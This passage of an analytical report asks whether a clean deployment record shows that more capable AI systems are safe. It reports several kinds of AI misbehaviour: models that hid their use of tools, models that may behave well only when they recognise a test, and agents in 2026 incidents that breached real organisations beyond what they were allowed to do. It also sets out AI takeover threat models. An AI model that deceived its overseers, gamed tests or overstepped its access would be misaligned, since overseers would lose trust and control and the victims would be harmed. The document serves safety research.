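The formula is only a rough guide when a test has no failures, and such a test cannot reveal the correlation. Rewording the prompts can reduce the problem. Angell and colleagues had an AI model rephrase harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobia raised the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%. Thousands of harmless answers to the original wording would have been little evidence of how the model would respond to the new one.

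Ordinary conversations contain few deliberate attempts to make a model fail, so they provide little evidence about how often such attempts succeed. Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attempt to break a model's safeguards. Ten million messages without a failure then include only 1,000 attempts, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10 million per message but 3 in 1,000 per attempt. If the true rate were that high, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also learn from refusals and share prompts that work, which can raise the failure rate suddenly after a long period without failures. The simulated attackers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did not adapt in this way.

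AI agents carry out tasks by using software tools, which gives them many chances to fail within one request. A typical task can involve hundreds of tool calls, any of which might delete a file or send data to the wrong place. Suppose a model has given 10,000 single answers without a failure, and each step of a 300-step task is independent and no riskier than one of those answers. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.03% per step but 8.6% per task. The developer would need 10,000 tasks without a failure to support a bound of 0.03% per task.

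Those 10,000 tasks would contain 3 million steps, but the steps would not count as 3 million independent trials, because the steps of a task share the same instructions and files, and an early mistake can affect every later step. Some failures also require a particular sequence of steps, so a test of single answers cannot produce them, however large it is.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

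Developers often choose test prompts because they are difficult or have caused trouble before, so the failure rate on those prompts is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried using real conversations instead. They removed an old model's reply from each conversation, had a new model write a replacement, and used an AI grader to check it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies was their forecast of the new model's rate after release, and they could later compare it with the actual rate.

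OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

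The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live service. On their main statistical measure, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. But the forecasts beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

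Replays also reduce the risk that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled almost every conventional test as a test, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays.

Agents are harder to replay, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second AI model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. When the second model had access to the original code and past tool responses, another model could not tell the imitated tools from the real ones. This makes the replays more credible, but an imitation based on past responses may still leave out a rare event that did not occur in any earlier task.

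Even a replay of this size misses very rare failures. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure at that threshold would happen 12,500 times a day. A catastrophic failure that occurred once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

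Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and the average error was 2.4×, compared with 1.75× for recent private data. Outside researchers could therefore use WildChat to roughly check on common chatbot failures, but Williams and colleagues did not test whether public data would work for agents.

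### Behaviours nobody thought to measure

All these forecasts start with a definition of failure. Jones and colleagues chose particular sentences and multiple-choice answers, and Angell and colleagues needed a judge to recognise harm. A forecast for one behaviour gives no estimate for a behaviour nobody has defined, even if both occur in the same answers.

Williams and colleagues tried to narrow this gap with an automated audit that searches the replayed conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. In a retrospective test, it found calculator hacking, which had first appeared with GPT-5.1. They call this limited evidence because it is only one example and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new, but they had set its detection threshold at about 3 cases per 100,000. A new behaviour just below that level could occur almost 3,000 times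 in 100 million replies without contradicting the result.

A grader in an audit can also read a harmful answer and fail to recognise it. Graders often detect deception by reading the model's written reasoning, but this method would stop working if future models hid their intentions or left important steps out of it.

Developers could learn more about rare failures that can occur in existing conversations by running more replays, or by replaying the riskiest conversations more often and correcting for the imbalance. Neither method would help with a failure that depends on a tool or ability the old model lacked, if nothing in the old conversations leads the new model to use it.

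## Does a clean AI deployment record carry over to more capable systems?

A clean record carries over to a more capable system for failures that the earlier system had the chance to cause and that someone would have noticed. It is much weaker evidence about harm that only a more capable system could do. AI researchers have argued for years about how much people can learn from the behaviour of weaker systems about a system able to cause a catastrophe.

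### The case for learning from use

OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to practise for it was to treat existing systems with much more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of misuse. It now regards AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, a developer can make the next system safer through what OpenAI calls *iterative deployment*, which means releasing the current system and learning from how people use and misuse it.

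The absence of a disaster cannot show that the caution over GPT-2 was excessive, although this account makes it look that way. If staff had put the chance of serious misuse at 10%, they should still have expected a 90% chance that the release would go well. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the post inclines OpenAI to release models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under such a standard, a short clean record would almost always favour release, because rare dangers seldom produce such evidence in advance.

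The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely more on how organisations adopt technology. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that a system would have to prove reliable in less critical work long before anyone let it make consequential decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much larger each round of testing could be than the last.

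Narayanan and Kapoor also give examples of systems that passed their early tests and then failed. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate when the company validated it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer in the test data. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved strangely in long conversations, which its developers apparently had not anticipated. The chatbot example supports iterative deployment, since the failure was instructive and did little harm. The sepsis tool supports it less well, because hospitals were already using it when the problem was found.

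### The case that the dangerous condition comes later

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in a 2025 book that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, which could threaten humanity's survival (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025).

Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that experience with weaker systems will not be enough. Any theory of how to survive an AI that could kill everyone has to come from experiments that would not kill everyone if they went wrong. Those experiments therefore use weaker AI, and a weaker AI that reasons correctly will know that it could not succeed in killing everyone. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion, since a thief who can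 tell the two situations apart will return the ten dollars.

His main engineering example is Mars Observer, a NASA probe launched in 1992. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the physics well and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth had reproduced 11 months in space. NASA lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that propellant vapours had leaked past a valve and built up in the feed lines during the flight, then exploded when the engine restarted.

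Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, defines the dangerous condition more exactly. AI has a *decisive strategic advantage* if it could kill or disempower all humans by trying. The first time this is true is the "first critical try". Carlsmith distinguishes four versions:

| Who could take over | Can people avoid reaching this point? |
|---|---|
| One AI agent acting alone | Plausibly, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each agent |
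| A group of agents working together | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Many agents seeking power separately within a short time | Harder still, because stopping the agents from coordinating does not prevent it |
| Many agents seeking power separately over a long time | Easier than the short version, because people have more time to notice and correct each case |

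Before the critical point, people are safe at least partly because an AI takeover would fail. After it, their safety depends on the AI not choosing to attempt one. An AI that has never been able to take over has no record of how it behaves when it can.

The first critical try will not necessarily go badly. Carlsmith points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water might be poisoned, but people don't worry because poison is so unlikely. People have also got difficult things like the moon landing right the first time by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough. He thinks the real worry is that AI may not allow this kind of practice. One success would not settle the matter either, because people might not know when the first critical try was happening, and a more powerful system could bring another.

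### Would a dangerous model give itself away early?

Both sides accept that people can learn from weaker systems, but they disagree about whether a model with dangerous motives would probably reveal them while still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's models have motives that would lead to catastrophe once a model could succeed. The models then spend several years in ordinary use, and nobody sees any sign of such motives. By Bayes' rule, the assessor's conclusion depends on how likely those motives were to show:

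| Chance that dangerous motives would have shown by now | Probability of dangerous motives after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

More conversations help only if they raise the figure in the first column. If a dangerous model would always wait until it could win, the assessor's estimate would still be 20% after a billion clean conversations.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about early tests implies a high figure for systems that lack common sense, such as the robot that steals paperclips. It gives less support for a high figure when a system understands what its testers want and behaves well to gain their trust. Narayanan and Kapoor call this possibility an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on defences outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge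 that some deception has already appeared in leading models.

Replies to Yudkowsky's essay quoted two AI researchers who are also fairly hopeful. Paul Christiano expects experiments to provide a lot of feedback about what works, and Sam Marks thinks that models may start to deceive people before they are good at it. One commenter defended Yudkowsky, saying he had always asked whether people would learn *enough*, which nobody can answer by showing that they will learn something. Another commenter said the disagreement was about how much transfers from weak systems to strong ones, and did not think the essay's arguments could settle that. This criticism seems right. Mars Observer shows that careful testing can fail, but it gives no reason to put the chance in the table at 10% rather than 90%.

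Another reply asked whether an AI system would face the same problem, since its first attempt at a takeover would also be new to it. If so, early attempts might fail and serve as warnings. Someone else doubted that a failed attempt would lead people to permanently prevent later ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and more research could help to find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. But astronomers could measure the asteroid's path from a safe distance, and Yudkowsky claims that nobody can safely make the decisive observation of a powerful AI. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, might provide a substitute for that observation. The AI Futures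 Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to giving such risks lower priority because they are classed as speculative. *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this does not show they will continue to resemble those of past technologies.

### Greater capability

Even without hidden motives, a record can fail to carry over because the new system can do more. Suppose an AI agent attempts something forbidden on 1 task in 1,000. The old model succeeds in 1 attempt out of 100, so it does harm once in 100,000 tasks and has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 tasks without doing harm. The new model makes such attempts just as often but succeeds half the time, so it does harm once in 2,000 tasks, 50 times as often as the old model.

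The developer would not have found this problem by logging only harm. Logging attempts as well would have shown about ten in those 10,000 tasks, enough to warn the developer before the new model was ready. Developers need to count failed attempts for the same reason that regulators count faults in nuclear plants, which is that they can be precursors of serious harm.

Models that work on longer tasks can fail in new ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company let some employees use a model trained for long-running work. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access after seeing new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. It then built new tests, monitored tasks from start to finish and gave users more control before restoring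 limited access.

OpenAI concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The failures appeared during limited use, and the company could act on them. The clean results from earlier tests had not carried over to longer tasks, so the case is evidence for releasing a new model to a few people first, however well it did in testing.

### Wider permissions

Many AI systems start by making suggestions that a person approves, and later act alone. Suppose a company's staff have reviewed 10,000 actions proposed by an AI agent, and none of those they approved did harm. By the rule of three, the risk per action is at most about 0.03% with the reviewers in place. If the reviewers stopped 95% of harmful actions, the risk without them could be as high as 0.6%, or 60 harmful actions in the next 10,000. The Therac-25's manufacturer overlooked a similar safeguard when it trusted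 software that had run on an older machine with hardware interlocks.

The company can reduce this uncertainty by recording what the reviewers reject. If they had rejected nothing harmful in 10,000 proposals, and had proved good at spotting harm in exercises, the company would have a much better case for removing them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that letting AI complete larger tasks from end to end will be "an ever-present temptation", and that the resulting risks will deter companies from doing it. The risks are more likely to deter companies when mistakes are frequent, because a long clean record makes a reviewer look like an unnecessary expense.

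### Models that can recognise a test

A model that can distinguish a test from real use might behave better in the test. GPT-5.2 could usually distinguish the two when Williams and colleagues asked it to, but this does not show that it does so unprompted or that doing so changes its behaviour.

If a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, the tests it recognised would provide no evidence about its behaviour in real use. Suppose it recognised 95% of 10,000 clean tests. Only the other 500 would be informative, and the upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 0.6% instead of 0.03%. If it recognised every test, the results would give no upper bound. Adding more tests that were just as recognisable would help very little.

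Deployment records are better in this respect, because the model is in real use and usually has no reason to think otherwise. This is a strong argument for iterative deployment, and for replaying real conversations before a release. But Yudkowsky's worry remains, because a model that cannot tell a test from a real conversation about a spreadsheet may still be able to tell when it has a chance to seize control of a data centre.

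### Copies with the same flaw

A popular model runs as many copies at once, so it builds up a large operating record quickly. But the copies share the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and so they share the same flaws. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day, and can contain up to ten failures on the same day.

| | If copies fail independently | If one trigger makes all of them fail |
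|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of more than ten failures on a given day | about 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of a year with no failures at all | almost zero | 69% |

The average is the same in both columns, but only the shared flaw is likely to overwhelm the company. A clean year would almost rule out the first column but leave the shared flaw in the second quite plausible, because the copies' 365,000 days of use count as only 365 independent trials of the shared trigger.

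Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same concern about many applications that rely on one model, and compare them to the Windows computers that worms infected in large numbers in the 2000s. Carlsmith describes how AI agents could act at the same time without planning to. A war or natural disaster might make it easier for all of them to gain power, or one agent's visible attempt might encourage the rest. Years of calm would provide little evidence about either situation.

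### The incidents of 2026

Several AI agents took harmful or unauthorised actions in 2026. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they help explain why earlier records looked clean.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

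The earlier record was clean mainly because the conditions were different. Ordinary conversations with one user at a time almost never test how hundreds of agents behave on a hacking task. OpenAI was also slow to identify its agents, doing so a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim made it public. The 700 agents should not count as 700 independent failures, because they were interacting with one another in a single test.

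Anthropic's case is a clearer example of late detection. On 30 July the company disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In June, the public record showed no breaches by Anthropic's models, although at least one evaluation had already gone wrong. Conditions also mattered, because a hacking test meant to stay inside a simulation had reached real systems.

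OpenAI learned in August of another incident, in which its AI had gained access to an Australian government portal in June. Until then, the company's record for June had looked clean. Delays like this matter most for a fast-growing service. If use grows by 20% a month, the latest two months contain about 31% of all use so far, and an analyst who counts them as safe will overstate the evidence of safety. Leaving them out until there has been time to discover failures would be more cautious.

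The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those test conditions was probably between 4% and 15%. That is far too high to call the risk low in those conditions, but the figure does not apply to ordinary conversations. Everyday use could still have a clean record, either because it rarely creates the same opportunities or because nobody examines it as closely. Small trials could also have missed the problem by chance. At a rate of 8%, ten runs would contain no unsanctioned action about 43% of the time.

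None of the four cases supports the view that the earlier record was clean because the risk was low everywhere. The cases also over-represent failures, since people write about the tests and deployments that go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, takes its cases from news reports and so shares their biases. Nobody can calculate an overall failure rate from incidents like these without knowing how many tasks agents completed safely.

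These incidents give some support to both sides of the dispute. Models misbehaved visibly while they were still unable to cause a catastrophe, as Marks expected, and developers had the chance to respond. But several incidents took weeks or months to come to light, and these models were not trying very hard to hide a plan for taking over. METR thought the Hugging Face attack came mainly from an effort to understand how the test's scoring worked. Catching that kind of misbehaviour shows little about whether people would catch a model waiting for a better opportunity.

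### How developers now argue that a model is safe

Developers rarely rely on past use alone to argue that a new system is safe. OpenAI treats lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future systems and training methods. It combines tests before and after release with several layers of protection, including safety training, monitoring and information security, so that an accident would require every layer to fail. For riskier models, it may limit access to trusted users or test them only in a secure setting. Under this approach, past deployment is mainly a source of ideas for new tests and safeguards.

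Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, has centred on Risk Reports and plans for future safety work. In September Anthropic also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Outside evaluators could make deployment records more trustworthy, especially if they can see the near misses and failed attempts that companies do not publish.

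A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its authors might claim that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. Past deployment supports these claims to very different degrees:

| Claim about the new model | What a clean record with older models adds |
|---|---|
| It is unable to cause a catastrophe | Very little, because the new model can do more and may have wider access |
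| Safeguards would stop it | A good deal, if they stopped real attempts and someone checked for attempts they missed |
| It would not try | Some, if dangerous motives would probably have shown in the older models |

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that even if researchers cannot solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, they can still catch and fix misaligned models. Developers can test this claim without waiting for a dangerous model by deliberately training a model to misbehave and checking whether their safeguards catch it. If the safeguards caught all of 50 independent attempts at misbehavior, the upper confidence bound on the share missed would still be about 6%, and a more capable model might be better at avoiding the safeguards.

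The plan also requires that developers can still correct a model after something goes wrong. Yudkowsky's example of how this can fail is Viking 1, a NASA lander that worked on Mars for six years. Its designers had made it able to receive new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna at Earth. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.
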